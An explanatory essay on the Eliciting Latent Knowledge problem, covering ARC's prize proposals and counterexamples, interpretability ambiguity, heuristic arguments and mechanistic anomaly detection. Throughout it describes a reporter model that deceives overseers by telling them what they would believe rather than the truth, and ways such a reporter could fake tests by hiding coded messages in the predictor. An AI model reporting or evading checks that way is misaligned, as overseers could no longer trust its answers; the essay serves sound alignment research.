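The translator contains no model of people, so the easiest way to get a predictor of people is to build one from scratch. The same is true of the scrambled simulator, because unscrambling it is harder than starting again. The test therefore penalises the ordinary simulator but treats the other two alike, and the scrambled simulator is smaller than the translator. Scrambling helps the translator a little by raising the point at which the two tie from 400 to 4,000 cells per object.

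One reader objected that real obfuscation takes far more computation than this. In a 2017 benchmark, obfuscating a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes. ARC answered that, for a given level of security, obfuscation multiplies a program's size by some constant, so the overhead doesn't matter if translation is sufficiently harder than simulation. That is a good answer under the worst-case standard, but a gap that large seems very unlikely in a real network, where simpler kinds of scrambling are a more serious worry. Researchers already find large networks hard to understand, and a loss that rewards a reporter for being hard to adapt could make them much harder to understand.

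The same reader argued that if one part of a network can use an activation, another network should be able to learn to use it too. ARC accepted that gradient descent could probably learn to use a scrambled reporter's activations, but said this isn't enough, because the test works only if it is easier to get a predictor of people from the scrambled simulator than from the translator. Neither side cited experiments. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) gives a related result from cryptographic theory for learned models such as neural networks, showing that defending against hidden backdoors is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

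### Small changes, few activations and compressed states

Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest first-round award, and was the only winner ARC listed for requiring the reporter to be continuous. In the idea's example, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames, so nobody watching the footage can tell. The translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator reports a missing diamond nine times and then a safe one. A loss could penalise such jumps.

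In 2021, Christiano could not define a small change in the world without relying on the footage. The most obvious definition is a small change in the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where a single "not" can be the difference between a safe diamond and a stolen one. The translator's answers would then change sharply while the predictor's activations barely changed, and a simulator's answers could easily change more smoothly.

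Trainers could ask the predictor to describe the world in a smoother way, but such a description may not always exist. The world also has jumps, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere completely different a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found any definition of continuity under which the translator does better than the simulator.

Other winners limited which activations the reporter may use. ARC already had counterexamples to the plain versions, where the reporter chooses a few activations or always gets the same ones. Some entrants added a second network, called a reconstructor, which predicts the footage from the activations the reporter has used. The reporter is penalised if the prediction is accurate. But activations that show what people will believe sometimes reveal less of the footage than activations that show the truth, and the penalty then favours the simulator.

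Another variation gives many reporters different random selections of activations, in the hope that some selections will be enough to translate but not to simulate. Suppose each reporter gets half of the activations, the translator needs 20 specific ones, and the simulator can use any one of 1,000 separate groups of five. Only about one selection in a million contains everything the translator needs, while practically every selection contains at least one complete group for the simulator. Even the few reporters that could translate can simulate instead. ARC wasn't sure these entries justified a prize, because their counterexamples were so similar to its own, but most of them had other ingredients that took more work to defeat.

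Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant identified only as P, suggested compressing the latent state before passing it to the reporter. Another model would turn the state into a short summary that could be used to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. Without the footage, it would be harder for the reporter to work out what a person would believe.

But the compressor can do the simulating itself. It works out how probable a person would find each combination of answers, then records one combination using a code that gives shorter descriptions to more likely ones. The resulting summary is shorter than an honest one because it leaves out everything in the latent state that means nothing to people. It also copies people's mistakes. The obvious way to build this summary requires going through every combination of answers, and 30 yes-or-no questions already have more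 than a billion. ARC said it wasn't clear whether the compressor could do the simulation with a realistic amount of computation, and that the proposal did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. It expected the best compressor to translate in some places and simulate in others.

### Putting the reporter's answers to work

Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to make changes inside the predictor and then checking whether the consequences make sense. Trainers would take the following steps:

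1. Take a scene and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question and a different answer, such as "the diamond is gone" instead of "the diamond is on the pedestal".
3. Find the smallest change to the latent state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what has changed.
5. Ask the reporter other questions, and have a person judge whether its answers are plausible.

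If the reporter reads its answer from the predictor's variables for the diamond, changing those variables should also change whatever the diamond affects, including the footage. This approach works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, but the Alignment Research Center didn't think this would be possible in general.

If the answers don't depend on fixed variables, a bad reporter can fake the test. It picks some part of the predictor's computation as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person who has seen the footage. If the signal has changed, the reporter reads the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person answering under that assumption. The smallest change that produces the new answer is then to write this message into the signal, so the search will find it. The reporter's other answers will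 also seem plausible, because they are what a person would expect.

Another proposal was to let the predictor save computation by using an AI that models human reasoning by doing inference in the human's Bayes net. Partway through its forecast, the predictor would pass this AI the reporter's description of the situation, then use the result in the rest of its computation. A reporter that simulates people would be useless for this, because the predictor would already have done the inference it was supposed to hand off.

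But an honest description may not be the best way to get useful work out of the other AI. The predictor might benefit from the result of a long calculation unrelated to the scene. It could describe a room with a computer that is running this calculation, and claim that what happens next depends on the result. The other AI would then work on the calculation, and its picture of the room would have almost nothing to do with the real one.

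Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes for proposing to train a sequence of reporters on gradually stronger predictors. ARC compared this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system honest early in training will stay honest because each update is small. Its counterexample was the Game of Life predictor that starts tracking gliders as well as cells. The predictor might learn to convert between the two, which would let the reporter adapt gradually. ARC assumed instead that the predictor would forecast better by using the same amount of code to improve its glider method, until that method replaced the cell method entirely.

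Some entries tried to get better judgements or better tests instead:

- **Increasingly careful judges.** Trainers label data with a series of judges, each more careful than the last, and hope that the reporter goes on to the truth. It may stop at a judge somewhat better than the best one in training, who still misses some tampering.
- **Simulated worlds.** Trainers know what really happens in a simulation, so they can label everything correctly. But simulations realistic enough to replace real data are prohibitively hard to build. If trainers use a learned simulator, they have to elicit that simulator's knowledge too.
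- **Missing data.** Trainers hide parts of the input at random, so that the simulator has to guess which clues people saw. The simulator can make the best guess it can, on the assumption that people were confident enough to label the scene.
- **Agreement.** Trainers keep the reporters that agree with most of the others. This can help only if some of them are already honest, and if training favours simulators, those will agree with each other.

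Trainers could also reward answers that help a person predict the later footage. But the simulator uses the predicted footage to work out what a person would believe, so its answers may help someone with an ordinary understanding of the world more than the truth would.

### Making the predictor think in human terms

All of these proposals accept that the predictor may have strange concepts. A participant in the discussion of the contest suggested training it to have familiar ones instead. The loss would include a reward for how easily people could find things they recognise in the predictor's internals. A predictor with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score better than one whose neurons match nothing people know. An honest reporter would then need only a small mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones.

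ARC's main objection to restricting a predictor to human concepts was that the predictor would be too uncompetitive. If the best forecasts come from concepts that people can't understand, the restricted predictor will forecast worse, and somebody else will build an unrestricted one.

Penalising the reporter seems to have the same problem, since it also steers training away from the result that takes the least computation, but it affects less of the system. Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and training the reporter takes 10. Doubling the reporter's computation raises the total from 110 to 120, about 9%, and leaves the forecasts unchanged, whereas restricting the predictor's concepts affects everything the system does. ARC hoped that the reporter would take much less computation than the predictor, but this was an assumption.

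It is also hard to say what the loss should reward. If it rewards neurons that interest the people studying them, training may add neurons that look interesting but have no effect on the forecast. Trainers would need to require that the forecast depend on the recognisable neurons, and ARC knew of no good way to define that dependence. To meet the worst-case standard, someone would also have to show that for every predictor with alien concepts there is an equally good one that people can understand.

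People who replied to the suggestion accepted that it might still work in practice if the forecasts got only slightly worse and developers agreed not to build the riskier kind of model. How much worse the forecasts would get is an empirical question. ARC's researchers knew how to avoid the problem by training a model to predict human forecasts, which gives up superhuman ability, but they knew of no method that would keep that ability, even with far more computing power.

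### What the counterexamples leave open

For most of the prizewinning entries, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to make a new pessimistic assumption. To defeat the entries that used a second AI, it assumed that a reporter can hide messages efficiently in its choice of a believable world. To defeat compression, it assumed that a calculation that would normally go through every possible world can be approximated with little computation. If either assumption were shown to be false, the corresponding proposal would again be a candidate solution. ARC also admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It warned that not winning a prize was only weak evidence about a proposal's value.

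Each of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) arguments shows that one method, or one family of methods, fails for some conceivable predictor. An impossibility proof would have to show this for every method, including those nobody has thought of. ARC said when it announced the contest that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers a whole class of methods, but only those that depend solely on the system's behaviour. It therefore does not cover most of the prizewinning proposals, which also used the predictor's internals.

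Nobody has shown that the difficult world on ARC's list can exist. Its features are all assumptions about what a powerful predictor might be like, and some of them might be incompatible. An entrant who proved that they were incompatible would have ruled out the counterexamples without proposing a new method.

Christiano and colleagues reported that, before the contest, Christiano saw perhaps a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how the problem looked. After the contest, Xu said that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't revealed a core obstruction. He thought there was maybe a one-in-three chance of a solution that works in the worst case. He didn't expect ARC to settle for an easier version until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason the original problem couldn't be solved.

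## Which reading of the activations is the right one

Researchers with the predictor's weights and activations could try to skip the reporter and find and read the predictor's representation of the diamond, which is the approach of mechanistic interpretability. In the simplest case that Christiano and colleagues consider, a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room. Researchers could look through the neurons by hand, or train a reporter that may use only a few of them, and either method should find it. They could still confuse it with a neuron for what a person would believe, but that neuron should depend on the forecast footage, whereas the footage should depend on the neuron for the diamond.

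The task gets harder when the concept is a complicated function of the activations. Suppose the formula for "the diamond is in the room" involves a million activations and runs to thousands of pages. A researcher who tries enough formulas of that length will find many that give the right answer in every scene people can check, but some will do so because of structure in the formula, not in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say a reporter can then easily "make up" the structure people are looking for. The problem is worst when the formula is more complex than the predictor itself.

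A researcher therefore needs a rule for choosing among readings, just as trainers need a regulariser for choosing among reporters. Christiano and colleagues expect the choice to combine checks that the readings of different parts of the network fit together with judgements about which reading is less likely to contain invented concepts. Until someone states the checks in full, nobody knows whether a set of checks that works on today's networks will work on more powerful ones.

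Interpretability researchers work more empirically than ARC, and try to extend what they learn from existing networks as networks improve. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes their field as guided by a belief that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand. It adds that the field doesn't yet share a formal definition of one.

### Can a person tell by looking?

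When ARC announced the prize results, an entrant asked about proposals to train several reporters and then pick out the honest one by inspecting them. The reply was that ARC would basically declare victory if a person could look at two reporters, one of them the direct translator, and tell which it was. But there was no account of how the person would tell. Without a clever new idea, they would have to use one of the existing proposals, and each of those has a counterexample.

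Another reader thought choosing among trained reporters differed from regularisation mostly in framing, since a precise enough test could be used either way. He expected a regulariser to be more efficient, because if training favours bad reporters, it might be hard to get any good ones to choose from. Somebody else saw an advantage in choosing afterwards, since feedback during training may reward deception. Picking the best of 1,000 finished reporters does put much less pressure on an imperfect test than millions of training steps that all push the reporter to pass it. But the honest reporter still has to be among the 1,000, and the test has to identify it.

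The entrant had proposed such a test, in which researchers would feed many reporters random inputs, far from the labelled scenes, and compare their answers. If training produces simulators more often than translators, the outliers are more likely to be translators. The objection was that the simulators wouldn't form one large group. There are exponentially many ways to modify a simulator so that it answers differently outside the training set, and training is still more likely to produce each modified version than the translator. With 20 independent modifications there are 2²⁰ versions, or about a million, so a translator would be one outlier among many. The entrant agreed that the test would provide minuscule evidence.

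### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers who study language had a similar problem before ARC named its own. They use probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations to read out one fact. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's success shows that the activations encode the fact, or only that the probe has learned to work it out.

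They probed ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They also ran a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

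| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the second could have done much of it by memorising. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the most common way to keep probes simple, didn't reliably help. Smaller hidden layers did, and so did stronger weight decay for some tasks.

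*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb, so the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a model with random weights and found much lower accuracy. Success on the control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly measure what the probe contributes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the way to check a probe.

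Hewitt and Liang were studying grammar, but their check could also be applied to the SmartVault. Researchers would give the scenes random labels and find that the kind of probe they trained to detect the diamond can't learn them. They would correctly conclude that the probe reads something the activations encode. But if the predictor also represents what a person would believe, a probe for that belief would be just as accurate on the labelled scenes and would pass the same check. Control tasks can identify a probe that memorises, but not which of two encoded facts a probe has found.

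### Finding any algorithm in any network

Researchers can also change a network's activations and see whether the output changes as it should. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such a test proves. One of its tasks uses sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next name should be "Juana". A simple algorithm first works out whether the names come in the order ABAB (A gives to B) or ABBA (B gives to A), and then outputs the recipient's name.

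To test whether a network uses this algorithm, the researchers take these steps:

1. They choose a map that turns a layer's activations into a new list of the same length, in a way that they can reverse. Some places in the list are to hold the order of the names.
2. They run the network on one sentence, but overwrite those places with their values from another sentence.
3. They turn the list back into activations, let the network finish, and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.

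If the first sentence has the order ABBA and the second ABAB, the answer about the mango should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". The score is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Gradient descent searches for the map with the highest score, and researchers usually allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues removed that restriction and proved that a map with a perfect score exists for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task.

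The proof needs some further assumptions. It must be possible to list all the inputs, as with sentences, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The proof relies mostly on the last two assumptions. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a powerful enough map can work out anything the algorithm would compute from it. The map can then find activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that the last two fail in some settings.

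Researchers were also able to find such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned the task with the names. Non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and they scored 100% on models with random weights. In a small network for a different task, the most complex map scored over 80% before the network was trained. A network with random weights doesn't use an algorithm for recognising who gave what to whom, so the map must have supplied it.

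The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map as an extreme form of overfitting. The score was low when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from training. So new cases can expose an invented reading if researchers know the right answers for them, as they do for new names, but nobody can label the cases that matter most in the vault.

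Sutter and colleagues were not writing about ARC's problem, but their result can be applied to it if the algorithm is a person's way of reasoning about the vault, with a variable for the diamond. The theorem requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs, so it covers only scenes where the person and the predictor forecast the same footage. In those scenes, a powerful enough map finds the person's reasoning inside the predictor, even if the predictor works completely differently. Overwriting the variable for the diamond also has the effects the person would expect. ARC's reply to Abram Demski's contest entry described a reporter that passes a test of this kind by reading changes in the predictor as coded messages.

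Christiano and colleagues give a related counterexample to bisimulation, the early proposal to match two models' states by their behaviour. Suppose a robber has tampered with the sensors, so that the world is in state X but looks to a person like state Y. Translating X as Y scores best on the proposal's objective, because it exactly reproduces how the person expects things to develop. The honest translation would be "a situation where the sensors look like Y".

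### Thousands of exact explanations

An obvious response is to allow only very simple readings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this leaves a single explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to list every circuit, meaning every part that might compute XOR on its own.

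In one network, researchers found 85 circuits that each gave the right output for every input with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit (45,543 in all). They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each could be. They found 159 placements with a perfect score on the swapping test, including at least one for each algorithm.

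Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR (at least one input is 1) if activations above 0.3 count as 1, and AND (both inputs are 1) if only those above 0.7 do. Both readings match the activations exactly, but they belong to different accounts of how the network computes XOR.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits. These counts are too low, because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest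 explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in the experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a very different explanation.

For the vault, many of these conflicts are harmless, because the owner of the diamond needs the readings to agree only about the diamond. Someone who wants to know whether both inputs are 1 can use the second reading of the made-up neuron and always be right, even if the first is a better account of how the network works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation can't be unique because it depends on the level of abstraction that researchers choose. In the Game of Life, for instance, an account in terms of cells and one in terms of gliders can both be true.

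The trouble is that the readings need to agree in scenes that people can't check. Méloux and colleagues could check all four combinations of inputs. If they had been unable to check the case where both inputs are 1, they could not have told a neuron that computes XOR from one that computes OR, because the two differ only in that case. Similarly, the translator and the simulator differ only when there is tampering that people can't detect.

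Méloux and colleagues suggest that, for some purposes, an explanation need only be good for predicting or controlling the network, much as physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and give identical predictions. This is sensible when the explanations agree about everything one wants to know. But the owner wants to know about the diamond, and two readings that predict the footage equally well can give opposite answers about it. Where researchers want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for every state of the network and to include a justification for whatever it leaves out. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this approach, since their maps may leave part of the activations unused.

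*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In one, several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well. In the other, researchers measure something different from what they claim, for example when they can read a concept from the activations and report that the network computes it. The first mistake becomes more likely as researchers allow larger and more complex explanations. A researcher who thinks a probe tracks the diamond, when it actually tracks what people believe about the diamond, could be making both.

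### Do good predictors share human concepts?

These results leave room for the more hopeful view that the right reading will usually be simple. People have concepts like "diamond" and "robber" because these help them predict what will happen, and a network that predicts well may develop similar concepts for the same reason. If the predictor has a simple variable for the diamond, ARC's dictionary is short. A penalty on size would then favour the translator over any simulator that has to include its own model of people, and researchers could ignore the elaborate maps that can find anything in any network.

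Christiano and colleagues accept that large language models may mostly use the same concepts as people, so that researchers only need to find them. Sutter and colleagues' experiments give this idea some support. They studied the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task with the names around training step 3,000. An elaborate map scored almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once training was complete, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Maps of intermediate complexity also reached perfect scores as training went on. Training seems to have put the order of the names into a form that is easy to read.

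Similarly, when Méloux and colleagues trained one small network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly with each added task, up to four. A network that has to use its neurons for many purposes may have fewer alternative readings. But the effect levelled off beyond four tasks, and these networks were very small.

The experiment with the names is weaker evidence than it looks. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take it as support for linear encoding but say they can't justify this formally. They also report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. In addition, they chose a variable that people already understood. An experiment like this can show that a network has a familiar concept in a simple form, but it gives little evidence about how much of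 the network's computation uses unfamiliar concepts.

The real disagreement is over how common such unfamiliar concepts are. Christiano and colleagues worry less about an AI that thinks in fundamental physics, partly because people doing science, and keeping track of how the new structures make up the old ones, might learn the new physics faster than gradient descent could. They worry most about messy mismatches, such as heuristics about how to think that are mixed up with beliefs about the world, or reasoning from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy of concepts. They concede that they lack a good language for describing such models, and they base much of their case on researchers in 2021 being able to recognise some of the structures inside large language models but not many of the others. Networks might also become harder to understand as they surpass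 human abilities.

Some of what looked alien in 2021 may only have looked that way because researchers were examining single neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, can find features that are easier to interpret than neurons. But as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, the same activations can be broken down in more than one way. Better tools have made the hopeful view more plausible, but researchers still have to choose among readings.

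Even if the predictor shares most human concepts, the exceptions matter because the vault searches through many plans. Suppose a simple reading of the diamond's location is right for 9,999 plans out of 10,000. A search through a million plans will include about 100 for which it is wrong. The vault looks for plans with good footage and reassuring answers, so when protecting the diamond is difficult, one of those 100 may well score best. An average accuracy of 99.99% is therefore weak evidence that the reading is right about the plan the vault carries out.

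Shared concepts can also make the wrong reading simpler. A predictor that forecasts what guards will do may have a variable for the guards' beliefs about the diamond that is as simple as its variable for the diamond. Reading either variable would give the right answer in every scene that people can label.

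## Explaining a prediction instead of translating beliefs

In 2021, the approach to ELK that most excited ARC, though one of its vaguest, was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Both kinds of reporter can give consistent answers, the translator because it describes a single world and the simulator because it constructs a believable story. ARC hoped to tell them apart by finding the reason for the consistency. Most of its research since then has grown out of this question, although by the end of 2022 that research no longer involved a reporter.

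### Why the answers fit together

People expect a diamond in the room at minute 10 to usually still be there at minute 11. The translator's answers match this expectation because something inside the predictor models diamonds as staying in place, and the translator reports this. The simulator's answers match it because the simulator searches for explanations of the footage that a person would accept, and people don't readily accept that a diamond has vanished.

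ARC thought of a reason as a way of verifying that the predictor and reporter together probably have a certain property. The crudest reason, "just because", is that someone ran the whole computation on many scenes and the answers fit. There is often a shorter one. If one neuron represents "diamond in the room at minute 10", another represents the same thing at minute 11, and a large weight connects them, then anyone who knows how these neurons typically behave can deduce the pattern without running the rest of the network. ARC wasn't sure this was the right view, and also considered defining a reason as a set of small local relationships that add up to a large one, or as a claim about which quantities are independent of each other.

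Training would then look for pairs, each consisting of a reporter and a reason for its consistency, and the penalty would depend on the reason. ARC had three ideas for this:

- Prefer simple reasons. The translator's consistency should follow directly from local facts about the predictor. For the simulator, one has to explain the correlations in the footage first, and then derive the consistency of the answers from those.
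- Prefer reasons that consist of facts about the predictor over reasons that consist of facts about the reporter. ARC didn't know how to define this.
- Treat consistency as evidence for a hypothesis H, that the person and the predictor are thinking about the same reality and the reporter matches up the right parts of their models. One would compare how probable it is to find a given reason if H is true with how probable it is for a random reporter.

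To illustrate the comparison above, suppose the odds on H start at one to a million. A certain reason turns up half the time if H is true, but only once in ten million times for a random reporter. Finding it multiplies the odds by five million, so H is now five times as likely to be true as false. But if we learn that the reporter adjusts its answers until they fit, the fit is no longer surprising and is no longer much evidence for H.

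ARC hoped this standard would be harder to cheat than the cross-input test. A reporter that fakes the right correlations does so by predicting what the trainers will check, and that prediction would be part of the reason for its consistency. But ARC admitted that it had no good account of what a reason is.

Christiano had put the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. By the end of 2022, nobody had solved ELK. ARC had moved almost entirely to the approach based on reasons and had spent much of the year trying to define an explanation. It's debatable whether this was the progress he had in mind. The new approach changed how ARC saw the problem, but it replaced the search for a regulariser with two other unsolved problems, defining an explanation and finding one automatically.

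### Estimates that stay open to revision

ARC wanted these explanations to be heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic argument is a chain of deductions that leads to an estimate, which further arguments can revise. Proof is too strict a standard here. If a predictor simulates physics in detail, nobody expects to prove from its weights that a diamond in the room will probably still be there a minute later.

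Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a default. If nobody knows of any connection between two quantities X and Y, the best estimate of their average product is the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

A random digit from 0 to 9 has a 0.5 chance of being even and a 0.3 chance of being divisible by 4 (0, 4 or 8). The default estimate for a digit being both is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Pointing out that every multiple of 4 is even corrects the estimate to 0.3 without anyone having to draw digits.

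Mathematicians often reason like this about questions they can't settle, such as whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. A number near one million has about a 7.2% chance of being prime. If the two numbers in a pair were independent, the chance that both are prime would be about 0.52%. But if one of them is odd, so is the other, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. They are also less likely than independent numbers to both avoid being multiples of 3, which lowers the estimate to 0.79%. After similar corrections for 5, 7 and so on, it settles at about 0.69%. Summing such estimates up to a million predicts 8,248 pairs, and there are 8,169.

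Christiano, Neyman and Xu use the term "heuristic estimator" for a procedure that turns arguments of this kind into estimates. They list properties that a coherent estimator should have, but no existing candidate has all of them. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones. This matters because someone who mentions only the true correlations that raise an estimate can push it as high as they like.

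One of ARC's candidate methods works through a network layer by layer. It starts with the averages, variances and correlations of the inputs, deduces the same statistics for the first layer's activations, and continues to the output. Where it has no information about a more complicated relationship among several activations, it assumes there is none. An explanation of the network would then consist of the relationships that this assumption misses. ARC later described its research as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, the practice of proving that programs behave as intended.

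### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

In November 2022, Christiano described how he and Xu hoped to use such explanations without a reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a set of scenes in which the camera shows a diamond and the diamond is really there. The predicted footage in these scenes follows a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, several cameras show it consistently from different angles, and it stays the same over time.

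The predictor's history could explain this pattern, since training made it match a world in which diamonds stay put. But the weights alone determine what the predictor computes, so there should also be an explanation that refers only to the weights and the kind of scenes it receives. Christiano calls this the mechanistic explanation, π. If the predictor models the world as lasting objects, π might be that a diamond is one of those objects. If it simulates physics, π might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

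When the predictor forecasts a diamond in some new scene, the method tests whether π explains this forecast too. Christiano considers three ways of stealing the diamond from a predictor of the physical kind:

- The robber swaps it for a fake between two frames. The arrangement of atoms didn't stay stable, and the image looks the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.
- The robber tampers with the camera, which then no longer records light from those atoms.
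- The robber leaves a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. Normally the arrangement persists because small disturbances can't change it. In this case there was an enormous disturbance, and somebody engineered it to leave the arrangement as it was.

Christiano thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason. If a robber managed it, Christiano thinks one could plausibly define that as not stealing the diamond. This approach handles the case of a perfect replica better than ARC's earlier criteria for knowledge, which needed an unclear counterfactual.

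He also suggests a small test case in the Game of Life. Two sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75) on a 100 by 100 grid each report whether their own cell is alive. In every training example where the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a glider has flown diagonally from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are the same, but a predictor that has learned the grid's rules arrives at them differently, and the one-glider explanation doesn't apply.

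This kind of anomaly detection depends on the predictor's internals, because the two forecasts can be identical even though the predictor computes them differently. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but an unusual scene may lead to a forecast for the normal reason, and an innocent-looking scene may lead to one for an abnormal reason.

Explaining a prediction also avoids translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. People supply the sensors and a set of scenes they trust, then treat whatever normally causes the footage as the thing they care about. The explanation can stay in the predictor's own terms, so nobody needs to find the variable for the diamond. This approach trains no reporter, so training can't produce a human simulator in its place.

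But this approach still depends on having the right explanation. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of exact explanations of how a tiny network computes XOR. Similarly, two explanations of why the footage shows a diamond might both fit every trusted scene but imply different answers about whether a new scene is normal. ARC's notion of explanation is meant to be stricter than theirs, since an explanation must deduce a statistical pattern from the weights, but nobody can check whether this removes the ambiguity until the notion is defined.

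### Which reasons to trust

A messy network probably has many reasons for predicting a diamond. Some of them may be bad even if the training scenes contain no tampering, because the predictor may still give tampering a small probability. The Alignment Research Center proposes to allow for this with a constant ε larger than the total probability of all bad reasons on the training scenes.

In the simplest case there are N separate reasons with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. The trainers don't know which are bad. They call a set of reasons plausibly good if its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N). For a new scene, they find the plausibly good set that explains the smallest share of the forecast. If that set explains none of it, they treat the scene as suspicious.

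Suppose a diamond in plain view accounts for 70% of the forecasts, a diamond seen in a mirror for 29.99%, and tampering for 0.01%, and ε is 0.1%. Every plausibly good set must include both plain view and the mirror, but it can leave out tampering. A new scene that shows a diamond because of tampering therefore gets flagged, while one that shows a diamond in a mirror passes.

This can also flag harmless scenes. If ε is one in a billion and the pattern has a billion equally important causes, the trainers can leave out any one of them, so any scene that depends on a single cause looks suspicious. Christiano considers this manageable, because the trainers could make ε smaller or ask the AI for a mix of plans whose reasons resemble the normal mix. He thinks it's more important that leaving out a reason works like removing a term from a sum. If the trainers' sets could accept or reject each scene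 independently, a set could treat any new scene either way, and the trainers would learn nothing from the test.

### Defences nobody has seen before

The method may also be too sensitive and flag legitimate defences. Suppose the diamond stayed safe in the training scenes because nobody tried to steal it. Then a robber comes, and the vault stops him with a defence it has never used. The diamond is still on camera, but for a new reason, so the method flags the defence as it would flag tampering.

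Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of Christiano's post, thought the typical important case would be like this, with people wanting the AI to do things for unusual reasons. That seems right for the SmartVault, since the owner bought the AI for its plans. Christiano addresses this in the post itself, saying that an AI can still do superhuman things while the footage shows the diamond for the normal reason, and that for some other uses it may be enough to flag the scene and have people look at it. He relies more on a possible fix.

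He doesn't think the problem can be fixed with a single sensor, because nothing distinguishes the diamond's safety from any other event that leads to a good reading. So he adds a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, or the defence works, the diamond's safety causes both the image and the plate's reading. When a robber tampers with both sensors, the two good readings have a common cause that doesn't involve the diamond's safety.

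The trainers now look for an explanation that covers nearly all of the training cases where both sensors look good and that also explains each sensor's reading separately in the new scene. Among such explanations, they choose the one that explains as little as possible about why the two sensors agree.

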